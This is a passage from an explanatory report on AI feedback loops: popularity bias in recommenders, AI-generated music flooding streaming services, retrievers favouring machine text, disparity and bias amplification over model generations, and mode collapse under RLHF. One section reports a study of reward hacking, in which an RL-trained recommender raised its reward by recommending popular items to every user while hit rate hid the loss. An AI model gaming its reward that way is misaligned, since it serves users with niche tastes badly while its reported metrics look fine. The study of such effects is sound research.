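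In the main runs, the recommender made every new choice, a setup the researchers describe as a stress test. When real choices made up half of the new data, the popularity bias and the inventions continued but were generally weaker. On the film data, A-LLMRec's ability to find the items people had chosen fell by up to 6% over the five periods when the recommender made every new choice, but rose by 24% when half of the new data came from real choices.

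The two simulations tested different designs and measured different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Yang and colleagues compared generative recommenders with older ones, and their favourable results concern categories and overlap between users. Park and colleagues compared recommendations with people's real choices, so their popularity results do not show whether a conventional recommender would have done better. Both simulations mostly found that popular items become more prominent as the loop repeats.

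### Why average accuracy hides the loss

Developers often judge a recommender by its hit rate, the share of test users whose next item appears in their top ten recommendations. A November study by Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, shows that hit rate can be a poor measure of variety. They trained a small language model on purchase histories, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to favour recommendations that earned a high reward. The reward was the score that the recommender SASRec gave each recommended item for that user.

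For sports products, the number of different items ranked first for any user fell from 840 to 169. The hit rate also fell, from 4.7% to 4.2%, so a developer might have noticed a problem. For beauty products, the number of different items ranked first fell from 1,317 to 837, but the hit rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%, a difference of about a dozen hits among 15,750 test users.

The hit rate can hide the loss for two reasons. More than 90% of the users had no hit to begin with, so their lists could all converge on the same few products without affecting the score. Gains on popular items can also offset losses on less popular ones, just as a language model's average error can stay level while its error on the tail doubles.

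Li and colleagues found losses of this kind when they grouped users by the popularity of their next item. For users whose next item was moderately popular, the hit rate fell by between about 9% and 56% across two datasets and two ways of coding items. The items that lost first place were less popular than those that kept it, but they were not obscure. In one run on beauty products, the typical item that lost first place was more popular than 81% of the catalogue.

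SASRec recommended a wide range of items when it ranked the beauty products directly, putting 3,407 different items first. The narrowness came from using its scores as rewards. Each score combines an item's average appeal with how well it suits the particular user. Suppose a shampoo averages 8 across all users and a handmade soap averages 3, but one user's scores are 7 for the shampoo and 5 for the soap. Relative to those averages, the soap suits this user better than the shampoo does, but the shampoo still earns the higher reward. A model can therefore raise its reward by recommending widely liked items to everyone.

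To test this explanation, the researchers trained one model on the items' average scores alone, and its first recommendations included only 32 different beauty products. When they instead subtracted each item's average from its score, the number rose to 1,830, but the hit rate fell to 8.1%. A simpler reward, based on whether the model ranked the user's actual next item highly, produced 1,659 different first recommendations and a hit rate of 8.8% for beauty products, both higher than before reinforcement learning.

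## What happens when machine-made items fill the catalogue?

A niche item can lose exposure even if the recommender never changes, because generative AI adds competing items to the catalogue much faster than people can. On the busiest days, more than half of the new tracks on the music service Deezer are now AI-generated. These tracks get 1% to 3% of all plays, so they have taken little listening away from human musicians so far. But Deezer excludes them from its recommendations, and they could take more listening away on a service that recommends them.

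### Uploads and listening

Deezer has counted fully AI-generated tracks with its own detector since the start of 2025. The table combines figures from Deezer (2025), Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, Deezer (2026) and Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of new tracks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% |
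| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

*Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in July that AI tracks had passed half of daily uploads for the first time. The October statement reports this only for peak days, so the average may still be slightly below half.

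These figures also imply that Deezer received about 77,000 other tracks a day in September 2025 and about 95,000 in April 2026. AI music has therefore added to the total, while human uploads have not shrunk.

AI tracks make up a much smaller share of plays than of uploads, but that share has also grown. When they made up 28% of uploads, they accounted for 0.5% of plays, according to ETCentric's *Spotify Is Allowing for Creative AI Use While Filtering Out Slop*. Deezer put the share of plays at 1% to 3% in both April and October 2026. Deezer also found that up to 85% of these plays in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts, typically to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks is about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays.

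The gap between uploads and plays may make dilution look milder than it is for new artists, because uploads include only new tracks while plays also include decades of older recordings. If tracks added since 2025 got 10% of all plays and AI tracks got 2%, AI tracks would have a fifth of the listening that goes to recent music.

Spotify publishes less informative figures. It receives around 100,000 new songs a day, a growing number of them made with AI, according to Bandwagon's *Spotify removes over 75 million AI-generated spam tracks*. ZME Science's *Spotify concedes AI is flooding its platform* quotes the company calling engagement with AI music "minimal", but gives no percentage.

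In October 2026 Spotify announced that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks and stopped recommending more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks, as Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) reports. These totals do not measure AI music, because spam includes duplicates and artificially short tracks, which people could upload long before music generators existed. An earlier Spotify post gave the same 75 million figure for a single year, so the figure does not show whether the problem is growing.

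Playlist data suggest that AI music has reached many listeners, but in small amounts. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of music streaming users in eight countries, 74% thought they had none. The two groups differ, so we cannot use these figures to calculate how many people were mistaken.

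The share of collections with at least one AI track can also be high when AI music is rare. If everyone had 200 saved tracks and AI music made up 0.42% of them, spread evenly, 57% of collections would contain at least one AI track.

There is less evidence about books. In September 2023, Amazon limited authors who publish through its Kindle service to three new titles a day. The limit slows mass uploading, but it provides no data on how many books machines wrote or how many people read them.

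### How dilution affects a niche musician

New tracks compete for a limited number of trial showings. Suppose a service could show each new human track to 25 listeners. If AI tracks come to make up 44% of uploads and the service treats all new tracks equally, each one gets 14 showings. For a ghazal that 8% of listeners would play, the chance that nobody plays it rises from 12% to 31%. If nobody plays it, ItemKNN has no data to base a recommendation on.

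Dilution can also reduce royalties. If a service divides a fixed sum in proportion to plays, AI tracks with 2% of plays receive 2% of the money. Deezer does not pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent, so if it identifies 85% of AI-track plays as fraudulent, the loss falls to about 0.3%. Wendel cites a much more alarming forecast, by CISAC (an association of authors' societies) and the consultancy PMP Strategy, that nearly 25% of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028. Losses on that scale would require AI music to attract far more listeners or replace paid work outside streaming.

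Both services try to prevent dilution by controlling what they recommend. Deezer removed 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. Spotify has introduced a badge for "AI Personas", artist profiles that do not represent a real person, and by default it does not recommend their music. A real person can still upload AI-generated songs without a badge, because the badge depends on who the artist is and not on how the music was made. Spotify is starting its reviews with artists above a certain audience size, which leaves out most of the long tail.

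Measures against machine-made spam can also hurt obscure human work. Belfiore reports that Deezer plans to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody has played for several months. If the second rule covers human recordings, a song that lost its exposure could then disappear even from search results. Spotify uses listener engagement as one signal of spam, and its verification badge for podcasts requires a sustained audience. A new programme in a small language may struggle to meet that standard.

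### Do ranking models prefer machine-written text?

Machine-made text may have an additional advantage, because some search systems rank it above human writing that means the same thing. Older systems score a page mainly by the words it shares with the query. A neural retriever instead converts the query and each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the query's.

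Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested word-matching and neural retrievers in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had language models rewrite human passages without changing the meaning, then put both versions in one collection. An unbiased retriever should favour each version about equally often, but the neural retrievers tended to rank the machine-written version higher. Dai and colleagues called this source bias. Neural rerankers, which re-sort the first results more carefully, also showed it, but word-matching methods did not.

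The size of the bias varies between retrievers and collections, but even a moderate bias could noticeably change the results. Suppose a retriever is twice as likely to select a machine-written page as an equally relevant human one. If 10% of the relevant pages were machine-written, roughly their share of the web in 2026, they would make up 18% of the results. If half were machine-written, those pages would make up 67%.

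Dai and colleagues suggest that machine-written passages have a more focused meaning and less noise, which makes them easier to match to a query. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) identifies a more specific cause: neural retrievers are built from language models and partly treat predictable wording as relevance. When the researchers had a model rewrite passages at different temperatures, the more predictable versions tended to get higher relevance scores. A low temperature can therefore also help a model's output rank above human writing.

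Later work has confirmed the bias but complicated the comparison with older methods. *Cocktail* (2024), a benchmark of 16 collections that mix human and machine text, found that more accurate neural retrievers tended to be more biased. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) concluded that word-matching systems have no built-in preference for either source. They favour whichever text has word frequencies closest to the query's.

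These experiments provide more evidence about what happens to human authors than about what happens to rare ideas. If a search engine replaces a human passage with a faithful rewrite, the author loses a reader, but people can still find the idea. A minority view is at a disadvantage when it has no machine-written version, because the human page expressing it then competes with polished machine-written pages on the majority view. Some of the preference for machine-written text may also be justified, since a rewrite can be clearer than the original.

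### A loop through search

Search can create a feedback loop without any retraining. A chatbot retrieves web pages and writes an answer based on them, and someone publishes the answer. The next chatbot retrieves that answer along with the older pages. As this repeats, the text that chatbots read before answering contains more and more machine writing.

In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this with three small language models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. Their miniature internet began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies (seven positive, seven neutral and six negative). In each round, every model read a random half of the posts and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin. It did this 40 times, and the researchers added one of its 40 sentences to the collection. After 60 rounds, the collection contained 180 machine-written posts and the original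 20.

To compare the models, the researchers converted the sentences into lists of numbers, averaged them for each model and measured the distances between the averages. The combined distance fell from about 20 to about 5. The models' answers took different perspectives at the start, but by the end they meant nearly the same thing. Each model's 40 answers had also become almost identical to one another.

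All the human posts stayed in the collection, as they do when training data accumulates, but their share fell from 100% to 10%. Keeping old human text therefore did not prevent the answers from converging. However, the models also read about 100 posts in the last round, compared with 10 in the first. Larger random samples resemble each other more closely, which could explain part of the convergence. Repeating the experiment with human posts added at the same rate would separate the two causes.

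Wang and colleagues also proved convergence in a simplified version, where each model is a mixture of bell curves with fixed centres and only the curves' weights change. The differences between these models disappear completely, but Wang and colleagues expect real language models to keep some differences because each has its own training.

The models in the simulation drew posts at random, so it does not include source bias. Real search engines rank pages, which could speed up the loop. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) included ranking when it simulated question answering with a collection that gained machine-written text in each round. The machine-written text consistently outranked the human text, which became less visible in the results.

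A loop through search is easier to undo than one through training. An operator can remove machine-written pages from the index or tell the model to answer without searching, and the model's original knowledge is still there. This works only if developers do not also train new models on the same pages.

### Could cheap production add niche items?

Generators could also lengthen the tail by making it worthwhile to produce things for very small audiences. If a service pays 0.3 cents per play, a recording that costs $600 needs 200,000 plays to break even, while one that costs $3 needs 1,000. At the lower cost, someone could make children's songs in a language with few speakers, or a piece for a single family's wedding.

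Earlier falls in the cost of recording did benefit listeners. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, studied the years from 2000 to 2008, when digital technology helped triple the number of new music releases. Record companies are poor at predicting which songs people will like, so some releases that would once have seemed too risky became successful. They estimated that the additional releases were worth many times more to listeners than better access to obscure existing songs.

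That result may not carry over to generated music. The new releases of the 2000s came from many different musicians, whereas thousands of users may now rely on the same few generators. If a generator's ghazals sound more like pop than real ghazals do, as Solak and colleagues found with Suno, a thousand of them add less variety to the catalogue than a thousand real ones would.

There is some demand for AI music. In Wendel's survey report, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated track at least once out of curiosity. That is weak evidence of lasting demand for niche work, and 41% wanted to filter such music out. In Brazil, 61% of respondents considered AI a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries surveyed.

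The uploads show little sign that long-tail music is flourishing. Deezer believes that most people who upload fully AI-generated tracks do so to commit fraud. However, the 85% figure refers to plays, so it does not show what proportion of the tracks are fraudulent. A few heavily manipulated tracks could account for most of the fake plays, while many honest tracks could have a handful of listeners each.

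Commercial licensing seems to favour variations on familiar music. Spotify has agreed with Universal Music Group and the publisher Kobalt to offer a paid tool that lets fans make covers and remixes of songs by participating artists and songwriters. Fans might use it to make versions that no record company would have funded, such as a pop song arranged for a village brass band. Every version would still start from a licensed song, and Kobalt's chief executive expects the tool to support the original songwriters.

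A music service could test whether generators serve neglected tastes by counting genuine repeat plays of AI tracks by genre and language, then comparing them with the amount of human music available in each. Repeat listening in genres with few human recordings would support the idea that they do. Deezer's current policy makes such listening less likely because it excludes AI-made songs in neglected languages from recommendations along with spam.

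## Which users and social groups lose most, and does bias become entrenched?

In studies of music, film, book and anime recommendations, people with unusual tastes tend to get less accurate recommendations than mainstream users. Some social groups also get worse service, but many of their members have mainstream tastes, so the two problems only partly overlap. Feedback loops can make either disadvantage grow. Bias has grown over many rounds in simulations where badly served users leave, and in experiments where developers repeatedly train the same model to prefer its own answers. In other experiments it levelled off, faded or hardly changed.

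### Listeners and viewers outside the mainstream

In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019), Himan Abdollahpouri and colleagues sorted users of the film site MovieLens by the share of popular films in their histories. Many common algorithms recommended a larger share of popular films than users' histories contained. The mismatch was greatest for the users with the least interest in popular films.

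Dominik Kowald and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2020 with 3,000 Last.fm users, divided into three groups by how closely their listening matched that of the whole site. The algorithms again favoured popular artists, and the least mainstream group got the least accurate recommendations. In 2022 Kowald and Emanuel Lacic found the same gap in accuracy across four datasets covering music, films, books and anime.

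The 2022 study also found that users with little interest in popular items tended to have long histories, so a lack of data about them does not explain the gap. A more likely cause is a lack of similar users, because most of these algorithms learn from overlaps between people's choices. *Support the Underground*, a 2021 study by Kowald and colleagues, fits this explanation. It divided Last.fm listeners with unusual tastes into four subgroups and found that recommendations were more accurate for subgroups that also listened to the others' music.

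All four studies tested algorithms on choices users had already made. They show who gets the worst recommendations at one point in time, but not whether the gap widens as a service retrains its recommender.

### How far do unusual tastes and social groups overlap?

The four subgroups in *Support the Underground* also differed demographically, so taste and social group are related. In 2018 Michael Ekstrand and colleagues compared recommendation accuracy by age and gender on film and music data. They found differences between groups, but larger groups did not always get better recommendations.

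Suppose a social group makes up 20% of a service's users, and 15% of its members have niche tastes, compared with 8% of everyone else. The group accounts for 32% of all niche users, but 85% of its members have mainstream tastes. Better recommendations for niche users would help this group more than others, but would do nothing for most of its members. Members who are poorly served for another reason, such as a voice assistant that misunderstands their accent, need a different remedy.

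A listener's taste can also be unusual only because of who else uses the service. A ghazal fan, for example, would have unusual taste on a service where most of the other users were American. Taste is then correlated with nationality, which may help explain why local music lost exposure under one of the algorithms that Lesota and colleagues simulated.

### Losses before any loop begins

Text by and about minorities can disappear before a developer trains the first model. Developers filter web pages to remove spam, pornography and abuse, and some filters also remove a disproportionate amount of harmless text from particular groups.

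In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined such a filter in C4, a widely used collection of English web text. C4's creators had discarded every page containing any word on a list of obscene or offensive terms. The filter removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier identified as African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive.

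If 1% of pages are in a dialect, and a word-list filter removes 42% of them but 6% of other pages, the dialect's share falls to about 0.6%. Applying the same list again would remove nothing more, because no remaining page contains a listed word. But a filter that ranks pages and keeps only the highest-scoring ones can cause further losses in every generation, as Le's experiment with likely text showed.

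Many developers train a classifier to recognise "high-quality" text instead of using a word list. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues applied a filter like the one used for GPT-3 to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not match other reasonable standards of quality, such as factual accuracy.

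These studies concern older datasets, and leading laboratories rarely publish their current filters in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Researchers who study only feedback loops also miss the loss, because they compare later models with a first model that was already trained on filtered text.

### When badly served users leave

A recommender or speech recogniser usually learns by minimising its average error. A small group contributes little to that average, so the system may serve it badly. If members of the group then leave, the next model has even less of their data to learn from. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls this process disparity amplification.

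In their model, the number of users from group k in the next round is

users next round = users now × fraction who stay + new users

The fraction who stay falls as the group's error rises. The developer then trains a new model on whoever remains, together with the newcomers.

Suppose a music service plays everyone the same mix of pop and ghazals. A ghazal fan's error is the square of the mix's pop share, and a pop fan's error is the square of its ghazal share. The service minimizes the average error by matching the share of ghazals in the mix to the share of ghazal fans among its users. The fraction of each group that leaves equals that group's error. Every round, 700 new pop fans and 300 new ghazal fans join.

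| Round | Pop fans | Ghazal fans | Ghazals in the mix | Ghazal fans who leave | All users who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| 2 | 1,337 | 453 | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| 3 | 1,951 | 500 | 20% | 63% | 16% |
| 4 | 2,570 | 483 | 16% | 71% | 13% |
| 5 | 3,206 | 441 | 12% | 77% | 11% |
| 6 | 3,859 | 400 | 9% | 82% | 9% |

Ghazal fans make up 30% of the newcomers in every round, but only 9% of the users by the sixth round. Meanwhile, the service has more users and loses a smaller fraction of them each round. A manager who watched only these overall figures would conclude that each new mix was better than the last.

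A gap can grow even between groups that start out equal. If equal numbers of pop and ghazal fans joined every round, the audience could settle at an even split, but any accidental gap would grow by about a quarter per round. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a fair balance is unstable whenever improving the service for one group harms the other enough. They also simulated two groups of equal size that a single classification rule could serve well. Random fluctuations upset the balance, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from one group remained.

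The music example exaggerates the conflict, because a real service can give each user a different mix. But personalisation also depends on data. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how a recommender gives less relevant suggestions to groups whose tastes it models less accurately, and how those groups engage less. Users in these groups may therefore supply less data even if they keep their accounts.

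Hashimoto and colleagues also tested part of the process with people. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English, varying the share of each from 10% to 90%. Online workers used the systems to retype tweets in one of the two dialects, then rated the systems and said whether they would keep using them. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the two user groups would grow or shrink, so they did not observe users actually leaving. The workers also did not have to be speakers of the dialect they typed.

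The proposed remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, trains the system to minimise a measure that ignores examples with small errors and gives the largest errors extra weight. A badly served group therefore influences training even if nobody has identified its members. In the simulated autocomplete service, this raised the minority group's retention from 70% to 85% and slightly lowered the majority's. But spam and mislabelled examples also produce large errors, so the method may give them extra weight too.

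### When predictions become the next model's data

A group can also become worse off even if none of its members leave. If a bank's model wrongly predicts that people from one neighbourhood won't repay loans, and the bank trains its next model on those predictions, the mistake enters the new model's training data as if it were correct. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied this process in chains of image models.

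The experiments used four image datasets. Two contained digits that the researchers had coloured to create an artificial majority and minority, and the models had to classify each digit as below five or not. The other two, CelebA and FairFace, contained photographs of faces. In the simpler experiments, one generator supplied all the images, and each classifier learned from labels assigned by the previous classifier.

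On the digits, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the classifier treated the two groups less and less equally. Wyllie and colleagues measured how much the groups differed in how often they received the favourable answer, and how much they differed in error rates. On the harder set of digits, both differences rose by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On FairFace, where the classifier predicted gender, accuracy fell from 57% to the level of guessing within ten generations.

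The damage was usually greater when each generator was also trained on the previous generator's images. On CelebA, the minority group eventually disappeared from the generated pictures. But the majority did not always take over. On the easier set of digits, the generator converged on a shape like an 8, which belonged to the favoured class, and both colour groups remained common. On FairFace, the images deteriorated badly, but the balance between groups persisted.

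A developer could easily miss these changes. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, it appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair. They could see the decline only when they used the original human-labelled data. A company without such data could not measure how far its models have drifted.

The researchers also simulated "algorithmic reparation", an idea from earlier work by Davis and colleagues. Its supporters argue that equal treatment is not enough when the data reflect past discrimination. They want developers to use models to redress that harm, or to withdraw a system if no version of it would be just. For each training step, the researchers drew somewhat more examples than they needed, then selected a set in which all combinations of group and label were as close to equal in number as possible.

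This made classifiers fairer on both digit datasets and on CelebA when only the labels passed from one generation to the next. It did not help on FairFace, because the generator rarely produced convincing faces from the smaller racial groups, which left too few to select. Repeatedly selecting a small group's images can also expose that group to more labelling errors. Wyllie and colleagues say that equal quotas are only a stand-in for reparation, since a just allocation would depend on the task and its history.

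In most of these experiments, each model learned only from the output of the model before it. The decline was much slower when half of the training data was real.

### Bias can grow without model collapse

Bias amplification means that a model increasingly favours a group or view it already favours. It can accompany model collapse, but each can occur alone. For example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 can turn a 60 to 40 split between two political views into 84 to 16 in two rounds. The bias has grown, even though both views are still common and the writing may be as fluent as before. If both sides instead lose half of their rarer arguments, variety falls but the balance between them does not change. In a real example, the quality of the FairFace images collapsed without one group becoming dominant.

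*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) links the growth of bias to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. If 85% of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, a model that samples faithfully will keep that share on average, but one that always picks the most likely word will describe every nurse as a woman, so bias can grow without any sampling error.

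Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tried to separate the two processes in a language model. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They had each model rewrite the collection by continuing short passages from the original articles, then trained the next model on the result. Another model, trained on news from the same period, classified each generated article by political leaning.

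After training on the balanced articles, GPT-2 produced text that the judge classed as right-leaning 54% of the time. This share rose to 68% by the sixth generation and then levelled off, while the text became repetitive and incoherent. Including a random tenth of the real articles in every round reduced both collapse and bias in this experiment. The text remained readable, and the right-leaning share was 42% in the tenth generation.

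Wang, Wu and colleagues then started with centrist articles only. Keeping a tenth of the real articles again prevented collapse, but the share of centrist output rose from 73% to 88%. They conclude that bias can grow even when collapse is under control. But all the real articles were centrist, so the model was moving closer to its training data, not exaggerating a bias in it. The result better supports the claim that keeping human data in training preserves whatever slant the data contain.

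Changes in the weights of 3,243 of the 9,216 GPT-2 neurons examined tracked changes in political leaning, and 1,033 tracked changes in text quality. Only 389 neurons were in both groups, close to the roughly 364 expected by chance if the groups were unrelated. This is consistent with separate processes driving the changes in political leaning and text quality. These are only correlations, though, and with so many neurons tested, hundreds would pass the statistical test by luck.

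The theoretical argument is stronger than either experiment. In the published version, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report simulations in which bias intensifies without sampling error, the main cause of model collapse. The figures on political bias are less certain. GPT-2 always generated the continuation it rated most likely, which suppresses minority content even in one round. The model that judged the output was trained on real news, so its ratings of garbled text may be unreliable.

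### Does bias keep growing?

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, argue that bias can grow before a model shows other signs of damage. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 short biographies, then on biographies it had written, for five rounds. To measure gender bias, they asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician, and compared its accuracy for men and women across 28 professions.

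The table shows the gap between men and women, where lower is fairer, and the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. Each model in these runs started training from its predecessor's weights. In one run, the model completed real biographies from their openings, and in the other it wrote new biographies when given three real examples.

| Round | Gap, completed biographies | MMLU | Gap, new biographies | MMLU |
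|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

The first round supports their claim, because the gap widened while general knowledge barely changed. The later rounds are less clear. In the run with new biographies, the gap shrank almost to its original size as the model's MMLU score fell to chance. The model did not necessarily become fairer in any useful sense, since a model that guesses makes as many mistakes about men as about women.

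The researchers also ran versions in which every round restarted from the same earlier model. With completed biographies, the gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round and then varied between 14 and 18 without rising steadily. Synthetic text may therefore increase a model's bias once without increasing it further in every generation. The human biographies had also widened the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, before any training on synthetic text.

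Experiments with images also give mixed results. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) gradually replaced the photographs in two standard collections with pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They used the mixtures to train models that match pictures to text or write captions. Bias did not increase uniformly, and on some tasks it decreased. They suggest that flaws in the generated pictures, such as blurry faces, and biases already present in the photographs may have affected the results. They did not retrain the image generator on its own output, so the study does not test whether bias builds up over repeated rounds of training.

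The broadest evidence against automatic growth comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave language models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then had each model write training data for the next. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait, on a scale up to 100. When the models wrote free-form documents, this happened in only 12 of 270 trials. Usually the trait stayed about the same or faded.

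The rare increases depended on small details. Some traits grew when each model wrote 30 documents, for example, but persisted or faded when it wrote 50. Models with stronger traits also tended to write worse, and one that became extremely "lucky" mostly produced strings of emojis. A developer would probably notice such a model before using it to train another.

Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, gave a different result. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answers as better than the original model's, to imitate users who come to prefer whatever a chatbot already does. Traits often grew until they reached an extreme when each round continued from the previous model's weights, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model.

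These traits were personality quirks and opinions, not prejudices about social groups, and the training sets were much smaller than those of commercial models. Real users also disagree and may stop preferring a trait once it becomes annoying. But companies update chatbots using people's preferences, so a bias that most raters like, or fail to notice, could grow with successive updates even if it would fade in ordinary training on web text.

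## Why do AI answers leave out minority viewpoints?

An AI model can give narrow answers even if people wrote all of its training text. A low sampling temperature is enough to make a minority view rare in its output. Post-training, which follows a language model's initial training on text, makes the model favour answers that people rate highly, and this can have the same effect even at a temperature of 1. In both cases, the model may still be able to give the minority view, but with a very low probability.

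### How a small preference becomes a large one

In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe where this training leads if it fully succeeds:

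new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a majority answer 90% of the time and a minority answer 10% of the time, and the minority answer's reward is 0.5 lower. Under the usual model of ratings, this gap means people prefer the majority answer in 62% of comparisons. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the minority answer's odds by exp(−5), or about 0.007, and its share falls from 10% to about 0.07%. Someone who asked the question 1,000 times would have a 47% chance of never seeing it. If β is 1, the penalty is stronger and the share falls only to 6.3%.

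GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety follows from the goal developers set, and would occur even if the training worked perfectly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents this kind of collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the original model could give keeps a probability above zero. A probability of 0.07% meets that condition, so the proof is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the pursuit of reward itself, which the penalty only counteracts.

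A better reward model would not solve the problem. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can almost eliminate a minority preference even if the rewards represent people's preferences exactly. For example, suppose 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, and the original model suggests each drink half the time. If β, the weight on staying close to the original model, is 0.1, the trained model suggests tea 0.02% of the time. With a β of 1, it suggests tea 30% of the time, which matches people's preferences, but only because the original model was evenly split. If the original model had suggested tea 10% of the time, training with the same β would reduce that to 4.5%.

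Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, chosen so that an ideally trained model would give answers in the proportions implied by the rewards. In experiments, this reduced the mismatch with those proportions by 29% for a model with seven billion parameters and by 41% for a smaller one. They measured the mismatch against the reward model's scores, so the result does not show that the answers matched real people's views.

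These formulas describe the end point of training. Developers often stop earlier, so the 0.07% is an illustration, not an estimate for any chatbot.

### A preference for familiar text

If two answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. But people may give the more familiar answer a higher rating even when it is no better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward as

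reward = true usefulness + α × log(original probability)

A positive α means that raters favour text that a language model can easily predict. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a collection of rated AI answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more predictable answer still tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model used to measure predictability. Some of this preference may be justified, since two correct answers can differ in clarity.

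With this reward, training raises the original probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2. Among equally useful answers, this has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, except that the model itself changes. The measured values of α cannot be used directly in this formula because they come from average per-token probabilities rather than the probabilities of whole answers.

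The proposed fix, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The most likely single joke is the same every time, but a likely list of five contains different jokes. The table shows the average diversity scores that *Verbalized Sampling* reports across several models. Scores range from 0, where all answers have the same meaning, to 100.

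| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for a list of answers with their probabilities, raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In a separate test, it recovered about two thirds of the diversity that the model had before post-training. But asking for a list without probabilities achieved between 59% and 89% of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for many answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request scored 92.8% for coverage and verbalized sampling scored 87.2%. Human raters did see some benefit from the probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the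 variety of stories at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities.

The method works because post-training leaves much of the original variety in place. Similarly, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model may correctly state how opinions are divided, yet give nearly the same opinion every time someone asks it to answer as a member of the public.

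### What happens at each stage of training

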